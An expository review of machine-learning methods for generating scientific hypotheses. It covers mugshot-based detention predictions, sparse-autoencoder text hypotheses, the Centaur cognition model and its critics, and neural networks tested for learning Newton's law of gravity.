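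An experiment gives more direct evidence that appearance can affect such decisions. The researchers randomly altered synthetic mugshots to look more or less groomed, or more or less heavy-faced, and attached a random charge and criminal record to each. Participants who played the judge were more likely to detain the less groomed and the thinner-faced defendants. The effect of grooming was as large as moving a defendant up 4 percentile points in predicted risk, and the effect of heaviness was as large as moving up 6. Because the alterations were random, poverty and real criminal records cannot explain the result. However, the alterations may also have changed something else about the faces, and the participants were not judges making real detention decisions.

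Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest experiments in real courts. Some hearings take place by video, so a court could vary the size of the screen on which the judge sees the defendant. If the face matters, the two traits should predict decisions better when the judge can see it clearly. In another experiment, researchers could help randomly chosen defendants tidy themselves up before the hearing.

### Letting software name the difference

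Ludwig and Mullainathan thought that language models might one day replace the people who named the differences. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) does this for text with a method called HypotheSAEs. The method starts with an *embedding*, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A *sparse autoencoder*, which researchers also use to study the internals of neural networks, converts this list into the activations of roughly a thousand units, only a few of which are active for any one text. For example, one unit might be active mainly for headlines about embarrassment.

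A lasso then selects the 20 units that best predict the outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. For each unit, a language model compares ten texts in which it is strongly active with ten in which it is weakly active, and describes how the two sets differ. These sets serve the same purpose as the altered faces, but they are real texts and may differ in many irrelevant ways. A second language model checks each description on 200 further texts.

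Movva and colleagues prove how faithful a description has to be. Let S(Z) be the difference in the average outcome between texts in which unit Z is active and texts in which it is not, and let S(Ẑ) be the same difference between texts that fit the description and texts that don't. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ, where δ = (1 − min{recall, precision}) / min{Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0]}

Suppose a unit is active in 10 per cent of headlines, and these win 60 per cent of their contests for clicks, while the rest win 48 per cent, so S(Z) is 0.12. If the description has a precision and recall of 0.95, δ is 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06, and the description must predict a difference in win rates of at least 0.06. If precision and recall are both 0.8, δ is 0.22, and the formula guarantees nothing. A moderately good description of a predictive unit may therefore not predict the outcome at all,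 so researchers have to test the description itself. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested theirs by having people rate real mugshots.

In that test, a language model labelled held-out texts according to each description. Across headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, 45 of the 60 descriptions were significantly related to the outcome, compared with 24 for the best of three other methods. Headlines that mentioned being surprised or shocked got more clicks, and those that asked the reader a question got fewer. For the speeches, Movva and colleagues also generated a larger set of hypotheses. Of these, 33 were significant, and 28 of those remained significant after the researchers controlled for 300 phrases that earlier work had linked to one party or the other.

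The website Upworthy, which published the headlines, randomly chose which of two versions each visitor saw, so the difference in clicks between them is a causal effect of the wording as a whole. Surprise may not be what caused the clicks, because a headline with more surprise may also be shorter or mention a video. Testing the effect of surprise would require pairs of headlines that differ only in surprise.

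Sparse autoencoders have disappointed some researchers who hoped to use them to control models. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that sparse autoencoders may be poor tools for acting on known concepts but good ones for discovering concepts that nobody had thought of. The results on headlines and speeches support the claim about discovery.

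*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) adds a check that the mugshot study lacks. It describes in words what makes a neuron in a monkey's visual system respond, then has a text-to-image model draw new pictures from the description alone. It tests whether the neuron's predicted responses to these pictures rank high among its predicted responses to 1.2 million photographs, with randomly chosen photographs as a control. Researchers could similarly generate faces from the description "well-groomed" and see whether the predicted risk of detention falls. A vague or mistaken description would probably fail such a test, even if people agreed on it.

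### Many hypotheses, one dataset

Software can propose hypotheses much faster than people can, and some will fit the data by luck. If a program tests 1,000 false hypotheses at the usual 5 per cent level, about 50 will pass. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5 per cent by the number of tests. Movva and colleagues tested 20 hypotheses at a time, so each had to pass at the 0.25 per cent level.

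No formula can easily correct for all the choices researchers make while looking at their results. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore put 19,009 arrests in what they call a lock-box and did not touch them until the journal had accepted the paper. Their main findings held up in these cases. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes software that looks for differences between two versions of a language model. The software similarly generates hypotheses from one set of prompts and tests them on another, using a judge model that isn't told which version wrote each answer. It also limits the expected share of false findings among those it accepts to 5 per cent.

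The separation is harder to maintain when software learns from each test before it proposes the next. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language-model agent proposes hypotheses and another tests them and reports back. If longer arguments are more persuasive, for instance, the system can check whether this is only because they cite more evidence. It applies a Bonferroni correction across the successive versions of each idea but not across different ideas, so about two out of 40 false ideas could still pass.

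Data scientists who reviewed the system's findings judged fewer than 5 per cent to be false, compared with 20 to 25 per cent for earlier methods. Sengupta and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment with a large consumer brand to test hypotheses about what makes people fill in a sign-up form, and report an increase of 344 per cent. This kind of evidence is still missing for judges, although the experiment supports only the hypotheses it tested.

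Neither a correction for many tests nor a lock-box protects against confounding. Sengupta and colleagues found that earlier methods had linked the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" to Republican speakers in Congress. The link was significant and predicted well, but the phrase is associated with whichever party has the majority, and the effect reversed in other sessions. Held-out speeches from the same sessions would have shown the same misleading link, just as held-out pneumonia patients showed the same pattern for asthma. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) partly addresses this by letting researchers specify the conditions within which the software should compare texts, but they must first suspect that the majority matters.

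## Predicting human choices: gambles and the Centaur model

Ludwig and Mullainathan used a network to find traits that nobody had connected with judges' decisions. Psychologists who study choices between gambles already have theories in the form of equations, and a network that predicts people's choices better than any theory can help them find which part of an equation is wrong. But researchers may also be tempted to treat accurate prediction as a theory in its own right. Critics say this happened with Centaur, a language model trained on choices from 160 psychology experiments.

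### Theories of choice as neural networks

A gamble is a list of payoffs, each with a probability. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) recorded which gamble people chose in each of 9,831 pairs, more than 30 times as many pairs as in the largest earlier dataset. They trained models on about 9,000 pairs and tested them on the rest.

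The simplest theory is that people prefer the gamble with the higher expected value, which is each payoff x multiplied by its probability p, added up. *Expected utility* theory replaces each payoff with its subjective worth, u(x). *Prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, also replaces each probability with a subjective weight, π(p):

V = Σ u(xᵢ) π(pᵢ)

Suppose gamble A offers a 10 per cent chance of winning $100 and a 90 per cent chance of losing $4, while B pays $4 for certain. In this invented example, the utility of a gain is its square root and a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain, so u(100) = 10, u(4) = 2 and u(−4) = −4. Suppose people also treat a 10 per cent chance as if it were 20 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance as if it were 70 per cent.

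| Theory | Value of A | Value of B | Preferred gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 4 = 6.4 | 4 | A |
| Expected utility | 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 4 = −2.6 | 2 | B |
| Prospect theory | 0.2 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 = −0.8 | 2 | B |

People don't all choose alike, so the theories also need a rule that turns values into percentages:

P(A) = exp(ηV(A)) / [exp(ηV(A)) + exp(ηV(B))]

The parameter η measures how consistently people choose the gamble with the higher value. If η = 0.5, prospect theory predicts that 20 per cent of people will choose A, and expected utility theory predicts 9 per cent.

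Theorists have proposed many formulas for u and π. Peterson and colleagues instead let neural networks learn these two curves from the data, while keeping the rest of each theory's equation fixed. If a model still predicts badly with plenty of data, the fault probably lies in the fixed part of the equation rather than in the choice of curves. The learned utility curve looked much like the ones theorists had proposed, with each extra dollar worth a little less than the one before.

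### Which assumption failed

Peterson and colleagues then removed the remaining assumptions. One network could assign a gamble any value instead of multiplying utilities by weights, but it still had to value each gamble separately. Another took both gambles together, and its prediction could depend on them in any way.

For new pairs of gambles, expected utility theory with a learned curve predicted the majority's choice 81.4 per cent of the time, prospect theory with learned curves 82.3 per cent, and the unrestricted network 84.8 per cent. Measured by squared error, the biggest improvement came from dropping the assumption that a gamble's value does not depend on the alternative.

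That assumption is stricter than it sounds. If 73 per cent of people prefer A to B, and 73 per cent prefer B to a third gamble C, the rule for P(A) requires 88 per cent to prefer A to C. If the value of A depends on the gamble it is compared with, the percentage who prefer A to C could be anything.

A population can break this rule even if every person obeys it, because the percentages average over people with different tastes. Peterson and colleagues partly addressed this objection with a second dataset of 1,000 pairs, in which they found similar results for individual participants.

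Multiplying utilities by weights seems a good approximation of how people value gambles, provided that the utility and weighting curves can change from one pair of gambles to the next. This holds even though the separate-value network had also beaten prospect theory. In another round of tests, the researchers restored the multiplication but let the curves change. Letting utility depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble hardly helped, while letting it depend on the payoffs in both gambles helped a lot.

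The resulting theory is a *mixture of theories*. It has two utility curves, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses more weight. It also has two probability curves, one that leaves probabilities unchanged and one that exaggerates small ones. A small network takes both gambles as input and sets how the curves are mixed. If it mixed the utility curves equally in the example above, losing $4 would count as −3 instead of −4, and the predicted share choosing A would rise from 20 to 26 per cent. When every outcome of one gamble beats every outcome of the other, the model uses a fixed probability instead.

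This model predicted the majority's choice 84.2 per cent of the time, almost as often as the unrestricted network, and needed less data. The mix of utility curves depends mostly on the largest and smallest payoffs and on how much the payoffs vary. Aversion to losses therefore changes with the gamble, whereas a single curve would imply that it is constant. This is new knowledge about people, and so an answer to Radford and Joseph's third question, but it doesn't explain what goes on in people's heads when the payoffs change. Peterson and colleagues expect that theorists will have to work that out.

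The ranking of theories also depended on the amount of data. With only as many pairs as earlier experiments had used, human-written theories beat the networks. Psychologists may have preferred simple theories partly because their datasets were too small to support complicated ones.

### Errors that a theory could avoid

To design the mixture, the researchers looked for pairs on which a classic theory and the best network disagreed. Three of them, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, had already described this procedure in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), calling it *scientific regret minimisation*. The paper starts from the usual advice to improve a theory by studying its largest errors. In a large dataset, though, many of these errors are noise that no theory could remove, which Lundberg and colleagues called irreducible error.

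Agrawal and colleagues therefore train a network on the same data and compare the theory with the network instead of with the answers. If f is the true pattern, g the theory's prediction and f̂ the network's, then

E[(f̂ − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E[(f̂ − f)²]

The first term on the right is the theory's real error, and the other two come from the network's own mistakes. More data shrinks those two terms but does not reduce the noise, so with enough data the network is a better guide than the answers. In practice nobody knows f, so Agrawal and colleagues assumed they had enough data once the network predicted better than the theory.

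They tried this on 15.2 million answers from the Moral Machine, a website where people choose whom a driverless car should kill in an unavoidable accident. In their starting theory, each character has a value, and the value of saving a side is the sum of its characters' values, minus a penalty if the car must swerve to save it and another if its pedestrians are crossing illegally.

| Dilemma | People who chose this | Theory | Network |
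|---|---|---|---|
| Kill four humans to save a dog and three cats | 99.4% | 11.5% | 16.8% |
| Stay in lane and kill a human crossing illegally, to save an animal crossing legally | 30.1% | 69.9% | 27.2% |

The theory and the network are probably right about the first row and the recorded figure wrong, even though the theory fits the data worst there. In 44 very similar dilemmas, only 11 to 26 per cent of people chose to kill the humans. Agrawal and colleagues call the discrepancy noise, but with 649 answers, chance should move the figure by only a point or two, so a fault in collecting the data seems more likely.

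The second row shows a real failure of the theory. Its two penalties combined outweighed the human's greater value, but most people saved the human. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favours humans over animals, looked for the next group of errors, and went through this cycle four times. The theory's accuracy rose from 75.6 to 76.8 per cent, the same as the network's, and a person could still understand every term in it.

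They also preregistered predictions for three of the new patterns and tested them on new participants. The first pattern was that people give criminals less of the protection they give other humans. In a choice between a human and a dog, participants saved criminals 11 to 28 per cent less often than other people. The second was that people seemed to excuse children who cross illegally unless an adult was with them, and three of the four expected differences appeared. The third concerned how people judge pedestrians when there is no crossing signal, and all four expected differences appeared.

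The method has two limitations. Comparing the theory with the network won't reveal a mistake that both make. The network may also predict well by using something the theory was never about, in which case the theory's error is avoidable, but the researcher learns little from it about what is wrong with the theory. This second problem became important with Centaur.

### One model for 160 experiments

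Scientific regret minimisation normally needs a huge dataset for each experiment. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a single model that might work for many experiments. They wrote out 160 experiments in ordinary language, including the instructions and every participant's choices. The collection, Psych-101, covers 60,092 people and 10.7 million choices, mostly from experiments on learning and decision-making. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the choices. They kept Llama's original parameters fixed and trained new ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number.

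The score for each choice is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what the person did, so lower is better. An average score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64 per cent, since exp(−0.44) = 0.64.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialist psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
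| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | None |

The first row covers the tenth of participants whom Binz and colleagues kept out of training. Centaur beat the specialist models in all but one experiment. The new story in the second row replaced spaceships with magic carpets in the *two-step task*. In this task, the first choice usually leads to a particular second choice, and only the second can bring a reward. In the last row, Centaur does better than Llama but still doesn't predict people's answers well, giving their actual answers a 19 per cent chance.

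The comparison put the specialist models at a disadvantage. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit such a model to each person, whereas this comparison gave everybody the same parameters. Centaur could adapt to each participant by reading their earlier choices. As with the predictions of life outcomes, how impressive Centaur's score looks depends partly on the baseline.

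Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur with brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. They used the numbers inside the model to predict activity in each brain region, and Centaur's numbers did this better than Llama's, although nobody had trained Centaur on brain data. In a second dataset, from five people reading sentences, fine-tuning raised the correlation by only about 0.007, with a confidence interval that almost reached zero. These results concern what information the model holds. A model that tracks the stage of the task and the latest reward would probably match some brain activity even if it didn't process that information as people do.

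### What the critics dispute

Few critics deny that Centaur predicts the next choice well in familiar experiments, but many doubt that it does so by working out how a person would approach the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that Centaur beat specialist models even when they gave it no task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models once they removed the record of past choices. They conclude that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as people's habit of repeating their last choice.

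Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the text given to Centaur in three ways for the four tasks it predicted best. Centaur still beat the specialist models on all four tasks when they deleted the instructions, and on two when they deleted everything except the choices. When they replaced the instructions with one to answer "J" every time, Centaur did not follow this instruction and still predicted the real choices better than the specialist models on all four tasks. Liu and Ding infer that Centaur does not truly understand instructions.

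The test that removed everything except the choices is good evidence for the shortcut. The test with the order to answer "J" is weaker evidence, because Centaur was predicting people who had never received that order. If the transcript shows somebody choosing other letters, a good model should predict that they will keep doing so. A fairer test would also give the altered instructions to people, and compare their choices with Centaur's when it has no earlier choices to copy. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it does use the description of the task.

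The shortcut also reflects real human behavior, since people's choices do depend on their earlier ones. Adding a term for such habits to each specialist model that lacks one would show how much of Centaur's lead remains. This would help answer Radford and Joseph's second question, why the model learned what it did.

Namazova and colleagues had Centaur make a series of choices, feeding its own answers back to it. Predicting a person's next choice from their earlier ones can be much easier. Suppose a person picks the left-hand option 55 times and then, after it stops giving rewards, picks the right-hand one 45 times. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right 98 times out of 99, but it would never switch if it were fed its own predictions. When the better option changed halfway through such a game, Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs not at all. Llama without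 fine-tuning came closer to the expected behaviour, although it was worse at predicting the next choice. The comparison data in this test came from a simple learning model, not from people.

The other two comparisons used human data. In the *horizon task*, people try the less certain option more often when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Centaur did not show this effect. It also made many more errors than people in a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, and a specialist model predicted human choices in that test better than Centaur did.

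Binz and colleagues had also run simulations, which they regard as a harder test than prediction. On the horizon task, they reported that Centaur earned an average reward of 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people, and did a similar amount of deliberate exploration. Similar rewards can come from quite different sequences of choices, and the two papers also disagree about the exploration. In the two-step task, Centaur reproduced the range of strategies found among people, from simply repeating rewarded choices to planning ahead. In a game where participants had to predict either people or an artificial agent, Centaur was right 64 per cent of the time about people and 35 per cent about the agent, which human participants had also found harder to predict. These results are evidence against the claim that Centaur can never behave like people by itself, but they do not explain its failures in other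 tasks.

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, tested whether Centaur shares people's limits. Science (2025) reported that critics pointed to its superhuman memory and reaction times. According to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Human Mind in Software It Is Alive* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven. This is strong evidence against the claim by Binz and colleagues that Centaur can simulate behaviour in "any experiment expressible in natural language", but weaker evidence against its predictions for experiments like those in Psych-101.

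Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, value the dataset but argue that nobody has severely tested the model on the effects that matter to psychological theory. They say that even if it behaved like a person, it is unclear what psychologists would have learned.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call the underlying mistake an "ascription fallacy". People commit it when they see a machine give the same output as a person and credit the machine with the process that explains the person's output. The researchers also object to one of Centaur's successes, predicting how long people take to respond. Centaur's estimates came from how uncertain its predictions were, so they added nothing beyond the choice probabilities it had learned to match.

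To show that other systems could do as well, Da Pelo and colleagues gave five ordinary language models information about the two-step task. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51, but the scores are not strictly comparable because the researchers estimated probabilities by asking for each answer 150 times. When they withheld information about the current trial's reward from two of the models, the scores rose to 0.67 and 0.69, about what guessing gives. This is weak evidence that ordinary models can match Centaur, but the argument that a good match to human choices does not reveal the underlying process does not depend on it.

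Da Pelo and colleagues also say that Centaur lacks the human mechanisms for this task, such as gradual learning from each reward and a memory that holds only a few items. The missing memory limit is clear from Centaur's design, but researchers would have to examine its internal computations to find out whether it computes something like a running estimate of each option's value.

| Criticism | That Centaur predicts well | That it does so for human reasons | That it teaches psychology anything |
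|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut through past choices (Xie and Zhu; Liu and Ding) | Disputed only where past choices are missing | Disputed | In doubt, if its lead over theories is mostly habit |
| Unlike people when it acts alone (Namazova and colleagues) | Disputed for whole sessions and for card sorting | Disputed | Disputed as a stand-in for participants |
| No human limits (Bowers and colleagues) | Disputed for unusual conditions | Disputed | Disputed |
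| No severe tests and no explanation (Bowers and colleagues) | Not disputed for familiar experiments | Untested | Disputed |
| Same output, different process (Da Pelo and colleagues) | Not disputed | Disputed | Disputed, if the only evidence is a good match |

In the *Nature* paper, Binz and colleagues partly answer the charge that they mistook prediction for a theory. They call a predictive model "an important step" towards a unified theory of the mind and leave the work of turning Centaur into such a theory to future research. They suggest examining its internal representations for hypotheses about people and then testing these in new experiments. Their claim is therefore weaker than their phrase "foundation model of human cognition" might suggest.

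### A decision strategy found with Centaur's help

Binz and colleagues also gave an example of what Centaur could teach. In an experiment by other researchers, participants chose between two products, each rated positively or negatively by four experts of known reliability. Binz and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to generate an explanation of the choices. According to that explanation, people choose the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie.

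They turned this into a formula and compared it with Centaur by the *Akaike information criterion*, a score that penalises both bad predictions and extra parameters, so lower is better. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5. They then inspected the ten choices on which Centaur most outperformed the rule. In these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.

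Suppose the ratings, from the most to the least reliable expert, are 1, 0, 0, 1 for product A and 0, 1, 1, 1 for product B. The rule picks B, by three positive ratings to two, but some people pick A. Binz and colleagues replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two strategies. One gives all the experts a weight of 1, and the other gives them weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The second strategy favours A by 1.125 to 0.875. If σ is the share of the second strategy, the difference between A and B is

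0.25σ − (1 − σ) = 1.25σ − 1

so a person with σ above 0.8 will tend to choose A. The new formula scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur.

Doubts about how Centaur predicts choices matter less here, because the new formula uses only the ratings, not past choices, and it fits the choices of real people. Even if Centaur's predictions had singled out the ten choices for the wrong reasons, the formula would still describe those choices. But Binz and colleagues tested the formula on the same participants whose choices they had used to develop it, whereas Agrawal and colleagues tested their moral rules on new people.

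The interpretation is less certain than the fit. Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine simple rules of thumb instead of adding up all the ratings with suitable weights. But an average of two sets of weights is itself a set of weights. With σ = 0.5, the formula gives the experts weights of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, and a person who added up the ratings with those weights would make the same choices. The rival model it outperformed used fixed weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for everyone. Psychologists therefore can't distinguish the two accounts from choices alone, but they could hide the ratings and record which ones people uncover. Someone who follows the most reliable expert can stop as soon as that expert prefers one product, while someone who adds up all the ratings has to look at every one.

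## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the law of gravity

Nobody knows the true equation for human choices, so neither Centaur's makers nor its critics could compare what it had learned with the right answer. For planets, physicists have had the right answer since 1687, when Isaac Newton published the law of gravitation:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force with which two bodies attract each other, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Johannes Kepler had already found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where the planet will be. Newton's law explains the ellipses and also covers tides, comets and falling apples.

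Two teams trained neural networks on orbits and then looked for Newton's law of gravity in the networks. Only the team that had built a good deal of physics into its network found it.

### A transformer trained on simulated orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that predicts a sequence well has also learned the process behind it. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the bodies' positions every week or every six months. They left out the planets' pull on each other, which is tiny compared with the star's.

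They then trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the next position in each sequence. Because this kind of transformer chooses from a fixed vocabulary, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU), where one AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Each bin is about 2 million kilometres wide.

The transformer predicted held-out orbits with an R² above 0.9999. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that predicts every planet will stay where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

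### The inductive bias probe

Anyone who learns from a few examples has to guess the rest, and a learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to guess in some ways rather than others. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's future depends only on its *state*: the masses, relative positions and relative velocities at that moment. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned this should also rely on the state when it learns a new task. Their test has five steps:

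1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a random weighted sum of the masses, positions and velocities, and calculate it for 100 examples.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the transformer on these examples, which means training it a little further to predict the new quantity.
3. Repeat this with other invented quantities until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
4. Give every copy the same new orbits, and measure how similar its predictions are for each pair of orbits.
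5. Compare these similarities with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the state itself instead of a list of positions.

Suppose one sequence records a planet every week and another every six months, and both end with the planet in the same state. Every invented quantity then has the same value for both sequences, so a network that relies on the state should give them nearly equal predictions in all 100 tasks. The test measures whether it does, regardless of whether the predictions are correct.

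The transformer did badly, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states. Vafa and colleagues got much the same result when they trained a transformer on simpler systems of two bodies with similar mass.

### Five formulas for one force

Vafa and colleagues also tested directly whether the transformer had learned the law of gravity. They fine-tuned it on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used *symbolic regression* to find the law its predictions followed.

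Ordinary regression fits the numbers in a formula the researcher has chosen, whereas symbolic regression also searches for the formula. The software combines variables, constants and operations such as addition and multiplication into candidate formulas, then changes and recombines those that fit best. It also penalises length, because a long enough formula can fit almost any data.

The search ran on five samples of 1,000 predictions and returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Two of them were

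F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

The first does not contain the distance. The search could find Newton's law, because it did so in all five samples when the researchers applied it to the predictions of an oracle that knew the state.

Vafa and colleagues write that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. A simpler interpretation is that its predictions follow no short formula. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, so the best fit would then depend on which points are in the sample. The five formulas are good evidence that no simple law describes the predictions, but weak evidence that the network contains five laws.

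The oracle also had the advantage of receiving the masses. One can infer almost nothing about a light planet's mass from its orbit, because the mass cancels out when one divides the force by it to get the acceleration. The transformer therefore had to learn the scale of the force from the two examples the researchers supplied for each test system. Its failure on our own solar system is more informative, because that test avoids this problem. The researchers rescaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1, and the rest follows from the planet's position relative to the Sun.

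Another of their experiments suggests why a network might learn so little about forces. They trained networks on the moves of the board game Othello, then fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong but still got the set of legal next moves right. Its original training had rewarded it only for predicting the next move, so it had learned just enough about the board to do that. Similarly, a network trained to predict a planet's next position may not need to learn about the forces acting on the planet.

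Scientists already use such models to predict unknown properties of new chemical compounds and proteins. But Vafa said in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that there seemed to be a long way to go even for basic mechanics.

### A network with physics built in

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) did recover Newton's law in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. Their data gave the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained their model on the first 30 years and held out the last three.

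Their *graph network* treats each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a link. It calculates the acceleration of body i as

aᵢ = (1/vᵢ) Σⱼ f(vᵢ, vⱼ, rᵢⱼ)

The sum runs over all the other bodies j. The displacement from one body to the other is rᵢⱼ, and f is a small neural network that turns it into a vector. Training adjusts f and a single number v for each body. The division by vᵢ comes from Newton's second law, that acceleration is force divided by mass. The model calculates f only once for each pair and reverses its sign for the second body, following Newton's third law, that every force has an equal and opposite one. Because of this design, f corresponds to a force and v to a mass.

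After training, Lemos and colleagues applied symbolic regression to f alone. Out of more than 100 million candidates, the formula with the best balance of fit and simplicity was

F = −G m₁m₂ **r** / r³

The vector **r** has length r, so the size of this force is proportional to 1/r², as in Newton's law.

The formula predicted the planets' orbits better than the network it came from, whose predictions drifted away from the true orbits after several months. When the researchers replaced f with the formula and estimated the masses again, their average error fell from 9.1 to 1.6 per cent. The predicted orbits were then as accurate as those from Newton's law with the correct masses. The masses that remained hard to estimate were those of bodies such as Venus, which has no moon and hardly moves anything else, so its mass has almost no effect on the data.

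### How much of the theory was there beforehand?

Besides Newton's second and third laws, Lemos and colleagues assumed that forces act between pairs of bodies and add up, that each body has one fixed mass, and that only relative positions matter. They rotated the data at random during training so that the network would treat all directions alike. They supplied distances as logarithms, which makes it easier to learn a power of the distance, and preferred short formulas.

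Training still had to determine how the force depends on distance and mass. The same network could have learned a force that falls with the cube of the distance, but not one that depends on three bodies at once or one that acts on a planet without acting back on the Sun. These assumptions do not make the result trivial, since Newton also had his laws of motion when he derived the law of gravitation from Kepler's results.

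The data also contained some theory. They came from NASA's HORIZONS ephemeris, a table of positions that astronomers calculate from a model of gravity fitted to observations. The table can therefore give positions for Neptune's moons every half hour since 1980, even though nobody observed them that often. The network learned from positions that already obeyed the law of gravity and had most telescope errors smoothed away.

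Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have recovered the law without such assumptions, and they doubt that anyone can discover a theory without making some. Vafa and colleagues call the approach promising. But comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of the design, because the training data also differed. Lemos and colleagues used accelerations of bodies that pull on one another, while Vafa and colleagues used positions of planets that do not.

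### Which training choices matter

Changing one choice at a time is a better way to find out why a network did or did not learn the law. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) did this with small transformers and simulated orbits around a fixed star.

Liu and colleagues first blamed the division of coordinates into bins for the network's failure to learn the law of gravity. A transformer represents each bin by its own list of numbers, which starts out random, so at first neighbouring bins have no more in common than distant ones. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, they looked for a weighted sum of each bin's numbers that would give its coordinate. The best one had an R² of 0.86. If every bin counts equally, this leaves a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. Without the distance between two points, a network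 cannot compute a force that depends on it. However, the later layers must recover much of the missing spatial information, or the predictions could not be so accurate.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates. Small errors built up as the network used its own predictions to make further ones, and some planets fell into the star or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training fixed this, and with the right amount of noise, these networks predicted better than the networks with bins.

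Even so, a network given the last 100 positions did not learn a Newtonian model of the orbit. The researchers used *linear probes*, which are weighted sums of a network's internal numbers fitted to reproduce a known quantity. The probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When the network was given only the last two positions, the probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The network given 100 positions made better long-range forecasts, so a researcher choosing between the two by accuracy would have picked the one that represented the force less precisely.

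Limiting the network to two positions is a stronger hint than it may seem. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so the network only has to learn the acceleration. In the simulation's units, a planet at distance 1 from the star ends up about 0.04 closer to it than straight-line motion would take it, and a planet at distance 2 ends up about 0.01 closer. A network can hardly make this prediction without calculating something proportional to the force. The star had the same mass in every simulation, so the network could not have learned how gravity depends on mass.

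| Network | What the researchers supplied | What training added |
|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues | Positions in 7,000 bins | Accurate predictions; no consistent force law after fine-tuning |
| Liu and colleagues, 100 positions | Ordinary coordinates and noise | The shape of the ellipse, and a rougher version of the force |
| Liu and colleagues, two positions | The same, and the assumption that two positions are enough | The force around one star |
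| Lemos and colleagues | Two laws of motion, forces between pairs, symmetries | The dependence on distance and mass, the masses, and G |

In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Ziming Liu defends the networks that learned ellipses. Liu points out that people can predict the flight of a ball without knowing any mechanics, and that several theories may fit equally well until someone tests them under more varied conditions. Liu expects training on more varied motion, including chaotic systems, to favour Newton's laws. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also treats Kepler's ellipse as a real gain in understanding over a smooth curve through the recorded positions in the sky. But Liu's statement that the transformer of Vafa and colleagues was "learning Kepler's laws" goes beyond the evidence, because the probes for ellipses were run on Liu's own networks.

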